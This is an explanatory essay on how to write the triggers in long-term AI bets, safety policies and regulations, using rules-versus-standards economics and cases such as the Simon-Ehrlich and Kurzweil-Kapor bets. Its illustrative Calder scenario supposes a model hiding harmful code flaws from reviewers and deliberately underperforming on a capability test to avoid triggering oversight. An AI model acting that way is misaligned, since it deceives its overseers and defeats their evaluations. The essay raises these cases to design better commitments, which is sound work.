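# Judge-resolved and mechanically resolved criteria in long-term AI commitments

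## Two ways to decide whether a commitment has come due

People, companies and governments make commitments about artificial intelligence (AI) that come due years later. For example, two forecasters might bet on what AI systems will do by 2035, a developer might promise stronger safeguards if its models become dangerous, or a legislature might impose duties on every model above a certain size. Each commitment contains a resolution criterion, the condition that determines who wins the bet, whether the promised action is due or whether the rule applies. The drafter can write that condition as a fixed number that anyone can check, or leave it to a judge who interprets it according to its purpose. Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards, and have studied it for decades in statutes and commercial contracts.

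### One promise, written twice

Suppose that in 2026 a developer called Calder lets its models edit the software that trains their successors, and human reviewers check a sample of the edits. Calder worries that a future model could hide harmful flaws from the reviewers, so it promises that a person will read every edit once a model can do this.

One draft of the promise uses a test score. Calder assembles 100 programs, and a model has to plant a flaw in each one and get it past reviewers who work with the tools of 2026. The promise comes due when a model gets 20 flaws past them. The other draft names Ines Okafor, a retired software auditor. Under that draft, the promise comes due when she concludes that a model can reliably hide harmful flaws from the reviewers Calder employs.

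In 2031 a Calder model gets 35 flaws past the reviewers in the test. By then Calder's own reviewers have worked for years with better tools, which catch all 35. Okafor watches Calder's reviewers for two weeks and concludes that the model cannot hide anything that matters. Calder must now pay people to read every edit under the first draft, but not under the second. Nobody cheated or misread the wording; the results differ because the test's reviewers no longer resemble Calder's.

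The first draft uses a mechanical criterion, which is settled by a stated number, date or source, without judgement. The second uses a judged criterion, which a named person or body settles by deciding what the parties meant the words to cover. Calder could also have combined the two, so that a number determines the result by default and a judge can correct it, or the reverse. For example, it could have promised to act at 20 flaws unless Okafor found within sixty days that the current reviewers catch them. In every version, the trigger is the event or measurement that makes the promised action due.

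Calder's purpose, as distinct from the criterion's wording, was to track whether a model could deceive its reviewers. The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Two kinds of error are possible when the score doesn't match the model's actual ability to deceive. The events of 2031 were a false trigger, because the criterion's wording was satisfied although the condition it was meant to detect was absent. A missed trigger is the opposite error. If the model had recognised the test and deliberately planted clumsy flaws, it might have scored 3 while reviewers missed the flaws in its real work, and Calder would have owed nothing.

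Okafor can make both errors too. A model that deceives the reviewers might deceive her, and a nervous auditor might see deception in ordinary bugs. Relying on a judge changes where the errors come from and perhaps how many there are, but there is no reason to expect it to eliminate them.

### Who picks the proxy, and when

Judges do not see a commitment's purpose directly either. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, point out that a court works from evidence, so it relies on some proxy however the parties draft the contract. If a contract calls for a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties have chosen the proxy at signing, and the court only has to determine the widget's weight. If it calls for a widget of "merchantable" quality, the court must first decide whether weight matters.

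One of their cases shows a judge doing this. The brewer Falstaff bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The seller later sued. To assess Falstaff's effort, the trial judge used as a benchmark the sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two other brewers roughly comparable in size and territory. Falstaff and the seller could have written that benchmark into the contract, but they skipped that work and had to litigate the question later.

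In Scott and Triantis's account, the drafter chooses who selects the proxy. At signing, the parties know their own business and share an interest in a measure that works. A court knows less about the business but can see how events turned out. The parties would know the most after the event, but by then each wants the measure that favours its own side. Scott and Triantis conclude that precise terms suit proxies that future events are unlikely to make unsuitable, while vague terms suit cases where the right measure depends on what happens.

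They use baseball to illustrate a second reason for vagueness. Few occupations produce more statistics, yet teams seldom pay players by the home run, because a player paid that way would try for home runs when the team needed something else. Teams more often pay bonuses for selection to the All-Star team, which depends on people judging the player's whole performance. An AI developer whose obligations begin when its model reaches a certain test score faces a similar temptation, because it also trains the model.

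### What a long horizon does

The horizon is the time between making a commitment and deciding whether it has come due. A long horizon makes both methods less reliable. Scott and Triantis describe a contract under which Eastern Air Lines bought jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to that of West Texas Sour crude, as published in a trade listing called Platts Oilgram. The listing was a sensible choice because it was public and easy to verify. After the oil crisis of the 1970s and government regulation, however, it no longer tracked the market price of crude. The contract provided no replacement, and the court declined to choose one.

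If a proxy has an independent 5% chance each year of ceasing to reflect what it was chosen to measure, the chance that this happens is 23% over five years, 40% over ten and 79% over thirty. The 5% is only an illustration, and the yearly risk for a measure of AI ability is probably a good deal higher, because the systems, the tests and the way people use both all change quickly.

The same calculation applies to a judge who has a 5% yearly chance of dying, retiring or going to work for one of the parties. Okafor might also remain the judge but change her mind about what counts as harmful. Some of these failures are harder to notice than others. Everyone will know if a judge dies, but a broken proxy is harder to notice because it still produces a clear, checkable number. It is also hard to notice when a judge has quietly acquired an interest in the result.

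An institution can outlast a person, but it needs funding. Long Bets, a site for multi-year wagers, reserves part of the investment growth on the stakes for the foundation that settles disputes. *Long Term Bets* estimates this fee at about 41% of the final pot for an even bet over thirty years, assuming a 4% real return and 2% inflation.

### The economics of rules and standards

The usual account of the costs is the legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for the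 people who must guess what they require and for the adjudicator who applies them to past conduct.

It follows that a rule pays when many similar cases will arise, since the drafter does the expensive work once and every later case is cheap. Write W for the cost of writing a criterion, A for the cost of applying it once, and n for the number of applications. The rule is cheaper when

n > (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule).

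Suppose Calder's test takes 200 days of work to build and 2 days for each run, while the clause about Okafor takes 10 days to negotiate and each of her inquiries takes 30. The two methods require equal work at 190 divided by 28, or about 6.8, applications.

| Number of applications | Test score, total days | Named judge, total days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 40 |
| 6 | 212 | 190 |
| 7 | 214 | 220 |
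| 60 | 320 | 1,810 |

Most AI commitments come due once or a few times, if at all, which seems at first to favour using a judge. The case for a judge is stronger still when the event may never happen. If there is a one in four chance that anyone will need Okafor's ruling, the expected work on it falls to 17.5 days, while Calder has to build the test either way.

At least for safety policies, the formula should use the number of times somebody must check whether a commitment has come due, not the number of times it does. Calder's promise may come due only once, but Calder has to check each time it trains a new model. At twelve models a year for five years, that makes 60 decisions, and the test is clearly the better choice. A bet needs a single decision, usually at a date the bettors fixed in advance. A law needs one for every model of every developer it covers.

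Kaplow's condition also requires the cases to be similar, and successive AI models may not be. How long a test stays informative therefore matters as much as how often it is used. If it stays informative for only six months, Calder has to rebuild it after every six models, and a judge costs less than a test used only six times.

Kaplow's analysis covers behaviour as well as cost. When people can work out more easily what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. This matters little in a bet about AI if neither bettor can affect the outcome, but it matters a great deal in a safety policy, which exists to change what the company does. Calder's engineers have to decide this week whether a person reads this week's edits, and a finding by Okafor six months later would be too late to help them. Scott and Triantis make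 the related point that hindsight is useful to the parties when the uncertainty clears up before performance is due, but can be a liability when the promisor has to act first.

A criterion can be mechanical without being detailed, though the two are easy to confuse. Kaplow separates the level of detail from the timing. "Twenty flaws out of 100" is mechanical but crude, while Okafor's instructions could list thirty pages of factors and still leave the decision to her.

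### When the number is cheap to write

Corporate acquisition agreements usually let the buyer walk away if the target company suffers a "material adverse change". Since the economic shock that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, commentators have urged the parties to replace this phrase with figures for revenue, earnings or share price. Choi and Triantis (2010) observe in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that such figures are easy to draft and cheap to verify. Yet the typical clause remains vague, even with billions of dollars at stake, so lower drafting costs cannot be the whole explanation for the vagueness.

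Choi and Triantis argue, first, that the figures are noisy. They correlate imperfectly with the real condition of the business, so they produce both false positives and false negatives. Second, the expense of a lawsuit can be useful. When the buyer tries to leave, a seller who knows the business is sound has much more reason to pay for a trial than one who knows it has collapsed, so the decision to sue gives the court information it could not easily get otherwise. This works only within a certain range of litigation costs relative to the sum in dispute, and Choi and Triantis do not compare it with the alternatives. It also requires an opponent with a stake and a forum in which to bring the claim. Two bettors may have both, but a company that writes its own safety policy and judges its own compliance may face neither.

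The point about noise applies to AI with little change. Anyone can write "10^26 operations" or "80% on the test" in a minute, but finding a number that will still fit the commitment's purpose when someone has to apply it takes 200 days. Kaplow's claim that rules are expensive to create is therefore best read as a claim about good rules. If a drafter skips that work, the rule will lead to errors later.

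Work on AI regulation has independently reached a similar position. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares precise rules with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It favours safety cases for deciding whether a deployment poses unacceptable risk, because the field changes fast and is poorly understood, developers hold much of the expertise, and the few companies involved can manage the work. It still recommends that regulators write specific rules for the risks they understand better, and that rules replace judgement as practices become established. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) takes nine safety practices from a British government paper and considers how specific each should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. Choosing separately for each practice seems right, since a single policy can contain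 one clause that can be settled by a number and another that needs a judge.

### What a wrong decision costs

The table of working days leaves out the harm from deciding wrongly, which matters more than the time spent. For Calder, a false trigger means paying people to read edits that the reviewers' tools had already made safe, while a missed trigger could mean a corrupted successor model that nobody suspects. If either a judge or a test lowered the chance of a missed trigger by even a few percentage points, the difference between 202 days and 40 would hardly matter.

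The harm from a wrong decision depends on the kind of commitment. In a bet, the bettor who was right loses some money and the credit for early insight that Wired saw in scientists' long-running wagers. Under a company safety policy, a missed trigger endangers people outside the company, who had no part in drafting the policy, while a false trigger loses the company time and revenue and harms its customers. A regulatory threshold affects the duties of a whole industry. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training reaches 10^25 arithmetic operations. An error burdens the developers of harmless models or leaves the public unprotected from dangerous ones.

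## Writing a number that still means something years later

The people who apply a criterion in 2031 may not have been present when the parties wrote it, and by then they may want it to mean different things. The figure in Calder's promise, "20 flaws out of 100", doesn't settle how to apply the criterion if Calder has revised the test twice since 2026, if a model reached 20 on one attempt and 14 on the next, or if the laboratory that ran the test has closed.

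### What the clause has to say

A fuller version of the promise could read:

> Calder will have a person read every edit once a Calder model averages 20 or more undetected flaws out of 100 over five runs of version 1 of the test, conducted by Northgate Laboratory. Only runs that finish by 31 December 2031 count, and only if Northgate publishes the results by 31 March 2032. If Northgate stops running the test, Calder has ninety days to find another laboratory that will run version 1. If it finds none, Calder must have a person read every edit from the ninety-first day.

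The clause starts with the quantity, including how many measurements go into it. Suppose a model's true success rate is 15%, below the 20% threshold. On a single run of 100 programs, it will still reach 20% about 11% of the time. Calder trains twelve models a year, so if all twelve are like this one, there is roughly a three in four chance that at least one triggers the promise by luck. Averaging five independent runs reduces each model's chance to below 0.2%. For sums of money, the drafter also has to say whether a price is adjusted for inflation and whether a return is net of fees.

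The safest publisher is one with its own reasons to keep publishing the number, such as a company that must report revenue to its shareholders. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus, whose bets come later) used the revenues of three prominent AI companies because these figures are public and verifiable. One of their conditions was that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter to the end of 2026. They knew the condition could trigger falsely. Marcus put his chance of losing at about 4%, mostly because of oddities such as fraud bringing down one of the companies while the market as a whole did fine.

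The clause has two dates because an event and the evidence for it can be months apart. If a developer has a model in November and publishes its scores in February, both sides could claim to be right under a single date of 31 December. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a public challenge to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, requires a public document that reports the test score. That rule is sensible for a bet, but it is a weakness in a safety policy because a capability that the company keeps to itself never counts.

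The last part covers the loss of the source, which the fuel contract between Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil did not cover. Calder's clause names a replacement and makes Calder bear the loss if none can be found, since Calder pays for the test and would otherwise gain by letting it lapse. Two bettors have no such imbalance and can agree to call the bet off. *A concrete bet offer* proposes a series of two-year contracts that the bettors renew until the final date, because distant payoffs motivate people weakly. Each renewal would also give the bettors a chance to replace a source that was no longer usable.

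A clause can have all of these parts and still fail to track its purpose.

### Metal prices and scarcity

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether natural resources were becoming scarcer, as Ehrlich believed. With the help of two colleagues, Ehrlich chose five metals: chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The two men bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price was higher ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost nearly 58% of its real value.

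The bet was well drafted. The prices were public, the formula was simple, and nobody disputed who had won. People drew a large conclusion from the result. Kevin Kelly (2008) wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that Simon's win had all but removed resource scarcity from the environmental debate.

The price history does not justify putting so much weight on Simon's win over Ehrlich. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (*Luck or Skill?*, 2009) reran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007, each time buying equal dollar amounts of the five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5%. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59%. The decade he and Simon chose was among the fifteen worst for the metals in the series. Kiel and colleagues point out that prices also respond to business cycles, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in the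 countries that mine the metals, any of which can hide a change in scarcity.

The 98 periods overlap heavily, and the series contains only ten complete separate decades, so the results don't show that Ehrlich was right. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues quote, had Simon winning five of ten decades and the century as a whole. Together, the two counts suggest that each man had a roughly even chance of winning in any one decade. The bet was therefore weak evidence about whether resources were becoming more or less scarce.

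The payoff was also lopsided. *Better lucky than good*, a later study, treats the bet as a short sale in which Simon sold Ehrlich's basket, hoping it would get cheaper. Prices cannot fall below zero, so Simon could win at most $1,000, but his potential losses had no limit.

Simon and Ehrlich could have learned much of this in 1980 by running their bet over the previous eighty years of metal prices, which would have shown how often the result depended on the starting year. They could have reduced the noise by averaging several years at each end or by adding more commodities, but price would still have been an imperfect measure of scarcity.

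The attempted rematch shows how hard it is to agree on a proxy once each side knows what the data look like. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a list of new bets at $1,000 each. *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* reproduces some of them: 2002–2004 would be warmer on average than 1992–1994, and the air would hold more carbon dioxide and more nitrous oxide in 2004 than in 1994. The temperature bet used three-year averages, an improvement on the original metals bet. Simon refused them all. *Truth Serum* recounts his objection that the measures were not about human well-being. In his analogy, he was willing to bet that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics, while his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track. Ehrlich and Schneider saw those same measures as early signs of harm to people. The two sides disagreed about which quantities mattered,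 and parties have to settle that before they bet because the bet cannot resolve it.

AI measures are harder to check against the past than metals were. Few benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have even five years of results, so a drafter can rarely see how a proxy behaved under different conditions.

### A prize that no longer exists

In January 2020 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2023) records the wording. A single system has to reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win" the Loebner Prize's silver medal, score 90% on a test of common-sense reading, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college admissions exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours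 of play.

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this sort, and nobody ever won its silver medal. Its organisers last held it in that form in 2018, let the public vote on chatbots in 2019, and then stopped.

The phrase "of the type that would win" describes a test that anyone could stage, so the question did not depend on the contest continuing. Metaculus' narrower question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), did depend on it because the drafter had named an institution rather than a procedure. That question opened on 24 September 2021 and closed as "Ambiguous" on 27 October.

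The procedure still has gaps. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs it from archived rules: four judges each spend 25 minutes questioning one program and one human, and the program must fool half of them. The post notes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges cannot tell the two apart and guess, the program fools each judge half the time. It then fools at least two of the four with probability 11/16, or about 69%, and fails almost one contest in three. The question includes the word "reliably" but does not specify how many contests that means.

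Other versions of the test are much easier. Alan Turing's own prediction involved only five minutes of questioning, and a commenter in *Large language models pass the Turing test* argues that AI has already fulfilled it, though a quarter of a century late. The Metaculus question also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. This may exclude the systems it was meant to identify, because a model trained on much of the public web has almost certainly seen more.

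By October 2026 the question was still open. Metaculus showed a median forecast of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of forecasts running from September 2026 to November 2029. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Because there is no contest to settle the Turing test, forecasters have to predict what AI can do, whether somebody will stage a contest, and how those three people would read the rules.

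### When the scores reach the top

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems. The best score at the time was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

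Someone drafting a ten-year commitment in the summer of 2025 might well have picked 90% on Tier 4 as a distant milestone, but models would have reached it in just over a year. The drafter would also have had to say whether the revised problems counted.

Measures without a fixed top score also stop being useful when their tasks become too easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In principle this figure can rise forever, but METR can only measure it with tasks that are hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

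In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, her article *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours and that her forecast looked much too low. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had promised to act at 40 hours, the best estimate would have been well short of that threshold, but the data could not have ruled out that the model had passed it. The top of the interval is about twelve times the bottom, which is about two years of progress at the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year.

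METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks was to design evaluations for METR, whose researchers scored the results and found none useful. Unlike checking whether code runs, deciding whether an evaluation is good takes a person. As the tasks get harder, more of the published number therefore depends on human judgement, even in a criterion that looks entirely mechanical.

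If a clause fixes version 1 of a test, every model may eventually pass it, but a clause that follows the latest version lets the publisher change what the promise means. Setting the trigger in the middle of the scale helps. A promise to act at 50% on Tier 4 would have come due while the test still worked, so later saturation would not have mattered. A trigger near the top, or one that depends on how fast scores are rising, needs a successor test. The drafter can require the publisher to run both tests on the same models for a while, so that people can convert scores between them.

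### Gary Marcus's lists

A list of separate tasks seems to avoid the weakness of any single measure. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, has offered two such lists. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus replied by offering a $100,000 bet. Musk would win if AI could do three of five things: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not answered when they wrote.

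In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted Marcus's challenge and bet that AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the odds at ten to one, so Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. The two men dropped the cooking task so that the bet would not depend on robot hardware, and they let a panel of judges with broad discretion decide the outcome.

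The panel has not ruled, and the deadline is a year away. The last column of the table is an assessment of how each task stood in December 2026 on an ordinary reading of the words.

| Task | Wording that could decide it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it | "know when to laugh" | Probably met |
| Answer questions about a new novel | "reliably" | Probably met |
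| Write short biographies and obituaries | No "obvious" hallucinations | Probably met |
| Learn a new video game in minutes or hours | "almost any" game | Uncertain |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases, over an unstated number of briefs | Probably met on a small sample |
| Write over 10,000 lines of code | "bug-free" | Depends on how hard one looks for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Whose taste counts | Open |
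| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Whose taste counts | Open |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Whether mathematics counts, and how much human help | Strong case in mathematics |
| Convert proofs for computer checking | "arbitrary" proofs | Met in substance |

The evidence is firmest for the last two rows. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, under one researcher, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a major open problem since 1991. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the bet calls for "scientific discoveries". A judge who reads the bet for its purpose would probably accept a proof of that importance, though one who reads it literally might not.

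These details could settle the bet. If the panel rejects the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, and he would lose by failing to meet either "bug-free" or "almost any". Few human programmers reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. When the bet was new, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but the abilities in dispute have since advanced a great deal. The 2022 list is easier to satisfy. Films, novels and proofs are three of its five tasks, so Musk would probably have won already if he had taken the bet.

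After writing the list, Marcus and Brundage noticed some of these problems and added that the obituaries should match those of the *New York Times* in length and quality. When the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it to 20 papers whose cited results already exist in computer-checked form, or can be traced back to such results within N further pages. The AI would have to convert all 20. They left N to be announced and gave the judges the final say. They also told the judges to ask whether a task was feasible at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide, so that a task would not fail merely because nobody had tried it. A purely mechanical list could hardly make that allowance, and almost everything that goes into the mechanical count to eight is a judgement.

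### Buffett's bet against hedge funds

The investor Warren Buffett made a ten-year bet on a number that still had a clear meaning when the bet ended. He claimed that an ordinary fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a selection of hedge funds from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017, after all fees and costs. Ted Seides of Protégé Partners took the other side and picked five funds of funds, each of which spread its money over many hedge funds. Long Bets hosted the wager, and the stakes were to grow to $1 million for the winner's charity. According to Kelly, Buffett put his chance of winning at 60%, and Protégé put its own at 85%.

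Buffett fell behind in the first year, 2008, when the index fund lost 37% and the five funds of funds lost an average of about 24%. By May 2017 the index fund was so far ahead that Seides conceded, seven months early. Buffett's letter to his shareholders for that year gives the final gains as 125.8% for the index fund and between 2.8% and 87.7% for the five funds of funds, which averaged about 36%. The charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received $2.2 million, because the bettors had moved the stakes from bonds into shares of Buffett's company.

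The number tracked its purpose because it measured Buffett's claim almost directly. He argued that hedge funds' fees cost investors more than their managers' skill earns, and the bet measured what investors had left after fees. The metals, by contrast, stood in for a much broader claim about scarcity. Using five funds of funds meant that one brilliant or disgraced manager could not decide the result, a risk that Remmelt and Marcus accepted by relying on three companies. Ten years was long enough to include a crash and a recovery, whereas Protégé would have won a one-year bet. The funds already had to calculate their returns for their own investors, so nobody had to maintain a special measure for the bet. Neither side could do much to move the S&P 500.

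Luck still played a part. Hedge funds are usually less exposed to the stock market than an index fund, so the result depended partly on whether shares had a good decade. The S&P 500 lost money from 2000 to 2009, even with dividends included, and Buffett could easily have lost the same bet over those years. His win is good evidence about fees, but weaker evidence than the margin suggests.

An AI commitment can copy this design when it concerns something people already measure for other reasons, such as a company's revenue, the price of computing or injuries per mile in driverless cars. Nobody keeps a regular record of how well a model could deceive its reviewers, so Calder has to build its own measure, pay to maintain it and decide in advance what happens when it stops being useful.

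## Leaving the decision to a judge: the record of Long Bets

Buffett and Seides did not need a judge for their bet, because both could see the funds' returns and Seides conceded. Long Bets, the site that hosted the bet, also accepts bets whose outcomes are much harder to determine. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded the site in 2002. As Kelly explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, they wanted to hold people accountable for their predictions by keeping a public list of them. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the site and acts as judge when bettors cannot agree on a winner.

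### How the site decides a bet

Anyone can publish a prediction on Long Bets for $50, under their real name and with an argument for why it matters. It becomes a bet when somebody challenges it and the two agree on stakes of at least $200 each. The bet must run for at least two years, and the winnings go to the winner's chosen charity.

The odds are always even, and one side always wins outright. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* justifies this by saying that a plain win or loss makes people write clearer terms and judge the result more clearly. The drawback is that a judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced cannot split the money.

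If both bettors are alive when the bet ends and agree on who won, their agreement is final. Otherwise the foundation decides and announces the result. It has little reason to favour either side, since it keeps half the growth on the stakes whoever wins, although the stakes keep earning while a bet stays open. The rules do not specify who within the foundation decides or how sure that person must be. Bettors who care about either point have to cover it in the terms of their bet.

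### The Turing test bet of 2002

In the first bet on Long Bets, Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 that one would. Alan Turing had not specified how long the questioning should last or how skilled the questioners should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) therefore sets out a detailed procedure, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor.

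The procedure starts with a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or nominate someone to take it. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent the views in his essay for the bet. These two members choose a third, and if they cannot agree, the foundation picks someone it considers qualified to hold a "middle ground" position. The committee then writes the detailed rules and appoints everyone else.

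| Step | Fixed in 2002 | Left to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three humans | Who they are, using its "best judgment" |
| Human comparison subjects, or "foils" | Three humans whom the judges do not know, even by reputation | Who they are, using its "best judgment" |
| Interviews | Each judge questions the computer and each foil by text for two hours, 24 hours in all | Equipment, instructions and checks against cheating |
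| First condition | The computer convinces at least two of the three judges that it is human | Nothing |
| Second condition | Judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils | Nothing |
| Repetition | At least three such trials in a session | How many of them the computer must pass |

The choice of people could matter more to the test than the numbers in the middle column. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) each explained why they expected to win, and both assumed good judges. Kapor imagined a smart judge determined to expose the machine, and Kurzweil wrote that the test works if the judge is competent, but neither wrote a skill requirement into the rules. Kapor's member of the committee will presumably want judges who have used chatbots for years and know how they typically respond, while Kurzweil's member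 will have no reason to want them. The third member then has the deciding vote, and may in effect decide the bet before the test begins. The choice of foils also matters, because the computer has to rank as highly as two of them, which will be easier if they give short, dull answers.

The committee has yet to write the rule in the last row of the table, on how many trials the computer must pass, and its choice could make a perfect imitator either very likely to win or very likely to lose. If the judges can only guess, so that each ranks the four candidates at random and labels the lowest as the machine, the computer meets both conditions in nine trials out of sixteen, or about 56%. Over a session of three trials, its chance of success is 92% if it has to pass one, 59% if it has to pass two and 18% if it has to pass all three.

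Kapor and Kurzweil can change their rules by agreement if a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or if it departs from Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence. If either man is unavailable, the committee takes over this power. The definition of a human will probably need such a change. It excludes anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced and gives "the use of an external computer" as an example. Read literally, it would bar almost every adult with a smartphone from serving as a judge, a foil or a member of the committee. The sensible reading is that nobody may consult a machine during the test, and the two men can amend the rule to say so. But while both are available, either can block a change that would hurt his side.

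### What recent Turing tests settle

The bet is still open, with three years to run. Kurzweil had an early chance to claim victory in June 2014, when the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Business Insider reported in *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) that he declined. He thought the chatbot was poor and posted a transcript of a conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he also expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

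The claims have become much less dubious. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the experiment reported in *Large language models pass the Turing test*. Each participant chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time.

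The result shows that most people can no longer recognise a well-prompted model in a short chat. It doesn't show whether a model can pass as human for two hours, which is 24 times as long, with judges whom a committee may have picked for their skill at catching machines. A longer interview gives the judge time to go back to earlier stories and look for contradictions. The best models of December 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.5 and might well pass such a test. However, commercial chatbots are generally trained to admit that they are machines, so somebody has to prepare one to pose as human. Anyone who asks for a session before the final one in 2029 must also pay for it.

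Forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance of a pass at 85% on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question the researcher Matthew Barnett wrote in 2020. That number combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about how three people not yet appointed will use their discretion. The forecast about AI is probably the easier one to make now.

### A million casualties, cause disputed

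Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400.

Under the detailed terms, which the writer Bob Ostertag reproduces, the bettors would count casualties using the highest figure from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) or "BPHS", apparently the British public health service. Casualties would "ideally" include people who needed hospital treatment but not those who died indirectly. Rees also defined bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terrorist attack but comes from inadvertence rather than malice. But he named no source for deciding whether an event had such a cause and set no standard of proof.

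Confirmed deaths alone took COVID-19 past the million mark in the second half of 2020. Some observers thought Rees had won. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) said he clearly had, citing 1.8 million deaths in 2020. But Rees had phrased the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. The outcome therefore depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

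The two men conferred by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then believed that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two agreed at once to wait for better evidence, according to their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). By June the expert consensus had weakened, and they conceded that the bet might never be settled. Long Bets' rules let the foundation decide whenever the bettors have not agreed on a winner, so it could have ruled at that point, but the two men postponed the decision themselves.

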